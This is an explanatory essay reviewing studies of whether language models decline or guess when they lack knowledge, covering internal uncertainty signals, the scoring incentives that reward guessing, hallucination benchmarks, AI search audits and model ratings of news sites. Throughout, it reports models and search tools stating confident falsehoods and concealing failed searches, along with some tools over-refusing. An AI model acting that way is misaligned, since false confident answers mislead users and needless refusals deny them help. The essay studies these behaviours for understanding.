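The evidence that the information exists is stronger than the evidence about how models use it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared two ways of picking out unknown names in questions that were otherwise identical. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, a detector reading Gemma 2 2B's internal state scored 0.98 on questions about capitals. The uncertainty in the model's output scored 0.55, so it barely reflected a distinction that was present in the internal state.

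It isn't settled why the distinction gets lost. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examined a model's response to "Norlandia", an invented place. An internal direction identified invented places perfectly, but it pushed the output away from declining, and a much larger signal pushed the model to repeat the name. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found a much closer connection between familiarity and refusal in Polish, where pushing unknown and invented names towards "familiar" cut refusals from 73% to zero. The connection may vary between models, or with the strength of the intervention.

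### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining directly, using the scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. They listed tokens that begin a declining reply, such as the start of "Unsure", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin:

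margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no answer, which made the best answering token about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the best declining one. The margin is measured before the model has written anything, but its sign matched whether the models then answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

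They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some need a document that the test's makers removed. In a pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models did detect a difference. Yet the margin still favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

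To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one in a network a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the training while steadily pushing every dial up, and separately while pushing every dial down. Most dials moved in the direction they were pushed. They labelled components as promoting answering if their dials stayed on despite the downward push, and as promoting declining if their dials stayed off despite the upward push. Together these make up the circuit, typically about 5% of a network's components.

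On unanswerable questions, the total push towards answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ended up declining. It then fell sharply when the model declined. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the fall that followed was too small to reverse it.

The correction is also weak. Amplifying the components that favor declining by up to three times cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful refusals from 32% to 42%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold left many wrongful answers, while amplifying the components that favor answering tenfold nearly eliminated wrongful refusals.

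Removing the answering components flipped 31.7% of cases from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This doesn't fit a simple account in which these components push the models to answer and a weaker set holds them back, because removing them should then have made the models decline more. The answering components apparently also carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer.

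Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to read the circuit's activity and decide when to decline. It raised correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. A classifier of the same size that read random components outside the circuit made no real difference. A rival detector that read the full internal state reached 79%, so the circuit isn't the only source of the information. Still, the models' own margins left much of that information unused. On two further question sets, the classifier gained about 7 points.

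This supports the premise only to the extent that unanswerable questions resemble obscure ones, and they differ in an important respect. If a passage omits the answer, the model can find that out by reading it. If someone asks when a small museum opened, the question has a known answer, and the model has to assess whether its own parameters contain it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that existing methods for making models decline don't distinguish a defect in the question from a gap in the model's knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study. Their circuit shows that a model can detect a problem and answer anyway, but not how often this happens with obscure subjects.

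### Asking about things that don't exist

PhantomBench is a closer test of how models handle obscure subjects. It contains 62,411 plausible terms and names that refer to nothing, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", made by recombining pieces of real ones. Each was included only if it never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply that describes one as real is therefore false, and nobody has to check the details. Another model judged whether each reply declined to answer, and counted guesses openly based on the parts of the name as declining.

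The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Across the six models that took the full test, 33.4% of replies went along with the invention when the question asked what something meant. When it asked whether the thing existed, only 16.2% did. The difference is larger in some other models. This table gives the percentage of invented terms that each model treated as real:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | Where is it from? |
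|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

GPT-OSS hardly ever says that an invented term exists when asked directly, but it usually gives an origin when asked where the term comes from. This is strong evidence against the idea that models can't detect such gaps in their knowledge. The question about origin assumes that the term exists, and the model accepts that assumption. Questions about meaning are also easier to answer without knowledge, since a definition can be vaguer than a date.

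Larger models didn't reliably make fewer errors. Llama 3.3 70B defined 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen 3 family, errors fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. The models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more on common ones, so some of the low error rates reflect general caution.

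Invented concepts are useful here mainly as stand-ins for rare ones. PhantomBench compares them with real concepts that appear no more than 15 times in the same document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real concepts and at 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare concepts. This is the best evidence that the premise applies to obscure subjects, although replies about rare real concepts, unlike those about invented ones, may be correct.

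A reply can also contain false information when the model declines to answer. Of 64 such replies checked by hand, 11 included a false claim about something related. For instance, a reply from Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt that the Delta Air train crash had happened, then mentioned a derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta. Web search often helps with invented subjects because it finds nothing, but it usually finds a few pages about a rare real subject.

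### What forcing an answer brings out

The strongest argument for discouraging "unsure" is that models sometimes give that response when they could have answered correctly. Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens that lead to "unsure" so that each model produced its next most likely output instead. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 70B's accuracy roughly doubled, from 11.2% to 23.0% on the most popular subjects and from 6.0% to 12.7% on the least popular. On questions about the least popular films, its accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

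They also report that the right answer was among Llama 3 8B's five most probable tokens 58% of the time. That figure is much too high, because a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, as "the" does with "Netherlands".

More than half of Llama 3 8B's replies to the general-knowledge questions were "unsure" or otherwise empty. Preventing the model from answering "unsure" added 2.5 correct answers per 100 questions about the least popular subjects. If nearly all the empty replies turned into answers, roughly 19 in 20 of the new answers were wrong. That error rate might be acceptable in a quiz with no penalty for guessing, but hardly in a system that people consult about a stranger or a medicine.

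Letting a model reason seems a better way to retrieve stored facts than forbidding it to decline, but reasoning doesn't cure false confidence. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), when a question lacks necessary information, reasoning models routinely note the gap as they reason, then fill it with an assumption and answer confidently. Reminding them that they may decline makes their answers more consistent with their own assessment. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) likewise found that a single instruction could bring a model's decision about whether to answer back in line with its judgment that something was unknowable.

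Whether readers learn of a gap in a model's knowledge therefore depends partly on the instructions the model is given. A model often has some signal that it doesn't know a subject, but the signal is already too weak, and an order to always answer leaves the model no way to express it. Users can unintentionally apply a milder form of the same pressure. Someone who asks what an obscure health institute recommends for back pain implies that the institute exists, and PhantomBench's results suggest that this person is more likely to get a made-up answer than someone who first asks whether the institute exists.

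## What it means to force an answer, and what follows

The argument's third premise is that a model made to answer without knowing the facts tends to state a falsehood confidently. The evidence for this is strong when the model is explicitly told to answer. In the clearest experiment, telling a model to guess added nearly ten wrong answers for every right one. The evidence is weaker that developers' scoring methods cause models to guess in ordinary use, or that chatbots spread more falsehoods because they stopped declining to answer. Models also differ greatly in how often they guess, so the premise describes some current products much better than others.

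### Orders, formats, scores and products

*Forced answering* is any arrangement that prevents a model from abstaining or penalizes it for doing so. It takes several forms, the simplest of which is a prompt that forbids "I don't know". For example, a shop might instruct its customer-service chatbot to answer every question. A customer who asks about the guarantee on a discontinued kettle will then get an answer, whether or not the terms it gives are accurate.

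An answer format can have the same effect without forbidding anything. A multiple-choice question with four options often has no box for "not sure". When a model fills in a spreadsheet of museums' opening years, an empty cell looks like unfinished work. A request for a 200-word biography similarly pushes a model to include details it may not know, such as where a woman was born, even if it has stored enough to describe her career.

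Scoring affects models earlier, during development. If a test scores refusals no better than wrong answers, a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest will tend to keep one that guesses, even though the test doesn't compel a model to answer any particular question.

A company can also build a product that always replies, such as a search page that puts a summary above the links for every query. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a product always replies because of an instruction, its training or a rule in the surrounding software.

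Researchers can show what a prompt causes by comparing results with and without it. The evidence about commercial product design and company incentives is weaker because researchers can't test them this way.

### What an instruction to guess does

Kalai and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) report the most direct test of the premise. They gave two small OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question twice, first plainly and then with a note saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

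| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

For every 100 questions, the note led GPT-5-mini to give about 62 fewer refusals, 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. Roughly 1 in 11 of the extra answers was right, slightly better than the 1 in 20 for Llama 3 8B on the least popular subjects when Tao and colleagues blocked its "unsure" replies. Both models gave mostly wrong answers when they could no longer decline.

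The note made GPT-5-mini behave almost exactly like o4-mini, which guessed without encouragement. On the plain questions, o4-mini would rank first by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini.

The experiment supports the "falsehood" part of the premise better than the "confident" part. Kalai and colleagues sorted replies into right, wrong and no answer, so "I would guess 1974" and "It opened in 1974" both count as wrong if the museum opened in 1981. They acknowledge that this three-way split is deliberately simple. SimpleQA also doesn't classify its questions by how popular their subjects are, so the wrong answers show what happens when a model lacks a fact for any reason, not only because the subject is obscure.

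### Producing a true statement and recognising one

The same paper explains mathematically where the false answers come from by comparing the task of producing true statements with the task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that produced only true statements would give false ones almost no probability, so anyone could use its probabilities to tell the two apart. So wherever it is hard to tell true statements from false ones, it must also be hard to produce only true ones.

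To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take all the plausible responses and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. They imagine a sorting test in which half the items are valid responses, appearing as often as they do in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The sorter labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

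share of generated responses that are errors ≥ 2 × (sorter's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often real text falls above the threshold and how often the model's own output does. Pre-training tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake a sorter can make. First, it may label a false response valid. Each such response appears in the sorting test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it is at least twice as likely in the model's output as in the test. Second, the sorter may label true responses invalid because they fall below the threshold. A calibrated model generates responses from below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text. But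 it gives each true response there a tiny probability, so nearly all the responses it generates from that group are false.

In the earlier example, a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold, which is 1/364 because there are 364 wrong dates, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the sorting test, so the sorter is wrong half the time. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

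The proof still holds even if the training text contains many examples of people saying "I don't know", so adding more of them to the pre-training data wouldn't solve the problem on its own.

### Facts that appear exactly once

How often a pre-trained model meets a question like this depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings and 200 of them are of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. A high share of one-off sightings suggests that many species remain unseen.

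Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The full formula subtracts small corrections for calibration, the number of possible wrong answers and the amount of data. Country capitals all appear many times, so the bound for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

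Facts that appear once are more a measure of the problem than its cause, because the unavoidable errors are on facts that never appear. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could reduce its error rate to about 20% in this example, the same rate as a program that memorised every birthday it saw and guessed the rest.

Real networks fall well short of that. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed around 1,000 repetitions to store facts at full capacity, so a fact that appears three or even thirty times may be lost too. The bound also assumes that people ask about facts as often as text mentions them, so it is too low for anyone who asks mainly about obscure subjects.

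Some hallucinations have a different cause. Language models are notorious for inventing references, even though few books and articles should be one-offs, since they appear on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network itself causes these errors because it stores titles less reliably than a database would. They also cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between one-off facts and hallucination.

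The bound applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can leave a model uncalibrated. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. Post-training could therefore remove these errors, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate explanation for why so many remain afterward.

### Why guessing scores higher than declining

Models guess even without being told to. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

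Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that developers judge models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Declining to answer scores zero, while a guess with any chance p of being right has an expected score of p. They prove that under accuracy scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer, some guess has a higher expected score than declining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score of a guess is

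p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold t is 3/4. A model that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 and should answer. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 and should decline. Scoring a refusal at 0.75 points and a wrong answer at 0 creates the same incentive.

Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers is enough to discourage guesses made with almost no information. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores worse on average than not answering once a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of a point. Almost any penalty should therefore be enough for very obscure subjects, provided the model acts on the signals it often has that it lacks the answer.

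Few tests give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations that feature in or make up four well-known leaderboards, and nine gave none. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a refusal could still score only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

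### A useful check that accuracy punishes

If this account is right, a developer who follows the leaderboards should have a reason to reject techniques that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested this prediction with four leading models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Their technique has the model answer each question twice, then judge whether the answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer; otherwise, it declines to answer. Invented answers tend to vary between attempts, as those about Kalai's birthday did.

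This table gives each model's results without and with the check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right, without → with | Wrong, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

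For three of the four models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, because some of the answers it withheld were right. Someone comparing the models on accuracy alone would conclude that the check made them worse.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which include the scoring rules in the question. For example, the instructions could give 1 point for a right answer and deduct 1 for a wrong one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Developers could run the same test with several penalties to see whether the model adjusts. The researchers want developers to add such rubrics to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, because a separate hallucination test is easy to overlook.

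Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The consistency check raised every model's score further.

But the models adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, the rubric made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

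Declining can't raise a score when errors carry no penalty, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. They report that the check helps under an open rubric even without a penalty, but the gain there, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro, comes from having two tries.

### How much scoring explains

Test scores may not be the main cause of guessing. The experiment shows that an accuracy ranking would discourage a developer from adopting a useful check, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. Companies might train models to answer freely even if every leaderboard penalised errors, because customers may prefer a chatbot that always gives an answer.

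OpenAI's models don't fit the theory well. GPT-5-mini is newer than o4-mini, scores lower on SimpleQA accuracy and declines to answer far more often, yet OpenAI released it. A company can evidently accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and it is more comfortable for a developer to attribute errors to the whole field's tests than to its own product decisions.

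Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical weakness, because ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. A model could learn to decline whenever a prompt mentions penalties and still guess when someone just asks who founded the village brass band. The proposal would help with obscure subjects only if the caution carried over to questions without a rubric, which this experiment didn't test.

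### The best models still guess, but some hardly do

One prominent test already penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, and the models answer them without web search or other tools.

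The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. The name is misleading because the rate isn't the share of all answers that are false.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of its responses that were wrong. The model did not give the right answer in 21% of its responses, and its hallucination rate, the share of those responses that were wrong answers, was about 57% (12/21).

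Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had a hallucination rate of 4%. That means at most 4 false answers per 100 questions, even if it got none right, which is about a third of Claude Fable 5.2's number. Claude Fable 5.2 still has the higher net score because it gets many more questions right. A person choosing between them has to decide whether the additional correct answers are worth several more false ones.

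A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

On the previous version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more freely than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was right 67.2% of the time, against 65.4% for the predecessor, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6%. As a share of all questions, its right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the two models' net scores were level, although the newer model would look clearly better on accuracy alone.

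Google's models changed much more. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro topped the new test in late 2025 with a net score of 13 but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Only four of the 40 models scored above zero. The next version's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Carbon's is close to zero. Evidently, a developer can largely train away guessing within about a year. The timing is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' view that developers improve what leaderboards measure, though Google may have had other reasons.

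Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes some of this penalty in the company's main ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With these weights, if a model gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, a guess raises its expected score only if the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

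For very accurate models, the formula can penalize a correct answer. When a correct answer replaces a refusal, fewer non-correct responses remain, so the existing errors make up a larger share of them. At Claude Fable 5.2's level, this would raise the hallucination rate enough to lower its index score slightly.

The test provides limited evidence about obscure subjects because its factual questions are hard but not graded by popularity. A model might fail on a technical point of tax law that thousands of documents discuss. The current scores also can't be compared exactly with those from late 2025. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has only 3,000 questions, after Artificial Analysis removed those that models had largely mastered. This lowered most models' net scores even though the models hadn't changed.

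### Equal knowledge, different caution

If forcing an answer turns missing knowledge into falsehoods, then when two models know the same amount, the one that declines more often should make fewer errors. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of models that comes close to this comparison. The researchers asked 25 models for overviews of random subjects from Wikidata. Each overview had to be about 200 words long and include three particular details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Software judged whether each reply described the right subject, described it wrongly or declined.

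The table gives shares of all replies. The last three rows follow from the rates the paper reports for each model.

| Model | Described the right subject | Described it wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.1% | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.5% | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.2% | 21.8% | 55.9% |

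Llama and Gemma recognised the same number of subjects, and both got about 52% of the requested details wrong in the replies that passed the first check. But Gemma almost never declined to answer, and it gave nearly twice as many false descriptions as Llama.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. The three shares add up to 100%, so if two models succeed equally often, the one that declines less must be wrong more often. The comparison also shows that a small model can decline nearly a third of the time and still recognise at least as many subjects as a similar model that always answers. This doesn't prove that the two have stored the same amount, since Llama might have been able to describe some of the subjects it declined to discuss. The software's judgments of whether a reply matched its subject also agreed with human judgments only 79% of the time.

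The more cautious GPT-5 mini gave far fewer false descriptions than GPT-4.1 mini, but it also described the right subject much less often, 46% of the time compared with 78%. Many people would accept some errors in exchange for that many extra answers, at least on subjects where a mistake does little harm. Robertson and colleagues conclude that declining too often makes a model much less useful, and they suggest that a refusal should include advice on where to look instead.

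A model can also decline often and still answer questions it should have declined. GPT-OSS 20B declined more than half the questions, yet about half of the descriptions it gave were wrong. GPT-5 mini described the wrong thing in only 8% of its answers.

The wording of the questions also pushes models to answer. A model can decline the whole request and get one point out of three, but if it starts an overview, leaving out a detail scores the same as getting it wrong. About 40% of replies from the more capable models had one of the three details wrong or missing. Someone reading such a reply would see a mostly accurate account of an obscure painter and couldn't easily tell which detail the model made up.

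### Search tools that would not say they had failed

Web search changes forced answering because a tool can now fail to find the right page. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools and reported the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

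The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, indicated any doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. In Columbia Journalism Review's earlier test of ChatGPT alone, it gave 153 wrong or partly wrong answers and indicated difficulty seven times.

The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than the free versions, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess.

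Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. It refused 104 of its 200 queries, TechSpot reported, and 66 of the 96 answers it gave were completely wrong. Because it declined so often, it still gave wrong answers to a smaller share of queries than ChatGPT did. But like GPT-OSS 20B, it was no better than its rivals at picking the questions it could answer.

This is good evidence that some products of early 2025 replied confidently after failing to find a page. It is weaker evidence about obscure subjects, because the publishers included *Time* and *National Geographic*, and some had blocked the tools' software from reading their sites. The researchers ran each query once, and they note that few people use chatbots this way. They didn't identify why the tools kept answering, which could have been because of an instruction, a scoring incentive or a product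 decision.

### When chatbots stopped declining

The rating company NewsGuard recorded the largest fall in refusals. Each month it prompts leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and always answered a year later. Over the same period, the share of replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

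NewsGuard attributes this to a trade-off in which chatbots, as they gained web search, stopped declining to answer and began to repeat unreliable pages, including some that propagandists had planted. But the share of replies that corrected the false claim also rose, from 51% in August 2024 to 65% a year later. Refusals fell by 31 points, while false answers rose by 17 and correct ones by 14.

The intermediate figures for June (NewsGuard, 2025) and July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) make a simple trade-off look less likely.

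| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between June and July, refusals and false answers both fell. Between July and August, refusals fell by only 5 points while false answers rose by 15, so at least 10 points of that rise must have come from something other than fewer refusals. The June audit tested claims that had spread that month, and a month with more convincing falsehoods would raise the error rate however the chatbots behaved. The samples are also small. In June each chatbot gave about 30 replies, so one reply moved its score by more than 3 points.

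Perplexity is a counterexample. The Decoder reported that it corrected every false claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to replace with answers, yet a year later it repeated false claims 47% of the time. Web search is an obvious possible cause for some of the other chatbots, since NewsGuard reports that they adopted it as they stopped declining to answer. An audit that compares only the start and end of the year can't separate the effect of reading bad pages from the effect of having to answer. Claude repeated false claims only 10% of the time in an audit where no chatbot declined, so answering every question doesn't by itself produce a high error rate.

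NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells source ratings and advertises its data as a way to fine-tune AI models and give them guardrails, so it benefits if developers conclude that their chatbots can't tell good sites from bad ones. That interest may have affected which result became the headline, though it's no reason to dismiss the counts. The same press release reports that the share of replies that either repeated a falsehood or declined to answer fell from 49% to 35%.

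Whether the chatbots got better or worse over the year depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, their score rose from 51 to 65. With a penalty equal to the credit for a correction, it fell from 33 to 30. With a penalty three times that size, which might suit a question about a medicine or an accusation against a private person, it fell from −3 to −40.

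## Judging the credibility of unfamiliar sources

When a model has stored nothing about a website, it can go by the site's name, read the page or decline to judge. The argument's fourth premise is that a model in this position can't tell weak sources from strong ones. That is roughly right if the model sees only a domain name, but too strong if it can read the site, in which case its mistakes often consist of rejecting sound outlets. Repetition does more to help weak sources. In a test of 13 models, every one favoured a social media user's claim over a government body's once the user's claim appeared twice.

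### Nine models and 7,523 news sites

Yang and Menczer audited how nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate a website's credibility when given only its domain name. They started from 11,520 websites that Hause Lin and colleagues had scored by combining six sets of expert ratings, and kept the 7,523 that were also among the 5.5 million most popular sites on the Tranco list, because some of the rest had shut down. The models had to rate each site from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they had no knowledge of it, and add a short explanation. All nine rated reuters.com between 0.9 and 1 and described it as a well-established news organisation.

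Yang and Menczer split the sites into ten equal groups by popularity and found that models rated a smaller share of the less popular ones. Larger models declined to rate sites more often than smaller models from the same company. Only 3,077 sites, or 40.9%, were rated by all nine models. That count excludes any site that even one model declined to rate, so individual models rated more.

To check what the ratings were based on, the researchers read every model's response for 200 randomly chosen sites. They counted two kinds of clear error: naming the wrong organisation, and rating a site the model had failed to identify. Smaller models made more of these errors than larger ones in the same family. The Llama models rated more sites than other companies' models but also tended to make more errors than OpenAI's, so some of the extra ratings were guesses. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons step by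 step before answering, had the highest error rate of OpenAI's models.

Even the least popular tenth of these sites isn't very obscure. Each had enough traffic to make the Tranco list, and some expert had thought it worth rating. A village news site with a few hundred readers would probably have met neither condition.

### Lyme disease and animal law

The American Lyme Disease Foundation runs aldf.com. Five of the nine models misidentified it as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and rated it 0.8 or 1. A sixth, o1-mini, rated it 0.7 and identified it as the site of the "American Lebanese Democratic Federation", which the model seems to have made up. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash declined to rate it.

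This is another example of the half-familiar name problem. Most of the models that went wrong filled the gap with facts they had stored about a well-known charity with the same initials. Larger models were not immune. The largest Llama model made the same mistake as the smallest, and the larger of the two Gemini models gave a perfect score of 1, while the smaller declined to answer. A majority vote among the models would also have produced the wrong answer.

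Someone who asked a chatbot about tick bites could therefore get medical claims from a site that was rated highly because it was mistaken for an animal charity. If the rating happened to be about right anyway, a comparison with expert scores would count it as a success. The 200 hand-checked cases are more useful than their number suggests because they can reveal such mistakes.

### What a correlation of 0.50 means

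Yang and Menczer compared the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and asks whether two judges put the sites in the same order. If d is the difference between a site's two ranks, and n is the number of sites, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. If experts rank five sites in the order A, B, C, D, E, a model that ranks them B, A, C, E, D has swapped two neighbouring pairs and scores 0.8. A model that ranks them C, B, A, E, D puts the experts' top site third and scores 0.5.

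On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.79, but the average between a model's ratings and the experts' was only 0.50. GPT-4o matched the experts best, at 0.55. GPT-3.5, an older model, also scored 0.50 in the same test, so the newer models were on average no better at matching the experts.

Experts also disagree with one another. Hernandes and Corsi (2024) point out in *LLMs Left, right, and center* that correlations between the rating services range from 0.32 to 0.90, so a model that correlates with the experts at about 0.5 is within that range. But disagreement among experts can't explain why models agree so much better with one another than with the experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models are summarising similar descriptions from overlapping training data. If so, asking a second chatbot about a doubtful site is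 a weak check, because it will often repeat the first one's mistake.

Some of the models' disagreement with the experts is also unrelated to obscurity. On 2,683 US sites with a known political audience, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more favorably than right-leaning ones, relative to the experts' scores. Telling a model to identify as a Republican reversed the tilt in every case.

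### Two gaps in the case for amplification

The audit's prompt told the models to answer −1 when they knew nothing about a site, and the larger models often did. Yang and Menczer warn about what happens when a system has no such option, but they inferred this rather than tested it. A test would be easy to run. Researchers could take the sites a model declined to rate, ask again without the −1 option, and see whether the new ratings favour weak sites. This would still not measure amplification, which depends on which sources a system uses in its answers.

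Yang and Menczer found that a site's popularity predicted whether a model would rate it. Among the sites that models did rate, however, there was no clear link between popularity and how well the ratings agreed with those of experts.

Selection probably explains much of this. A model that declines when it has stored nothing about a site will mostly rate the unpopular sites it has some information about. Its record on those is weak evidence of how it would do on the others. If so, declining filtered out sites the model knew nothing about, and forcing an answer would remove that filter. This explanation fits the cautious models better than the Llama models, which declined less.

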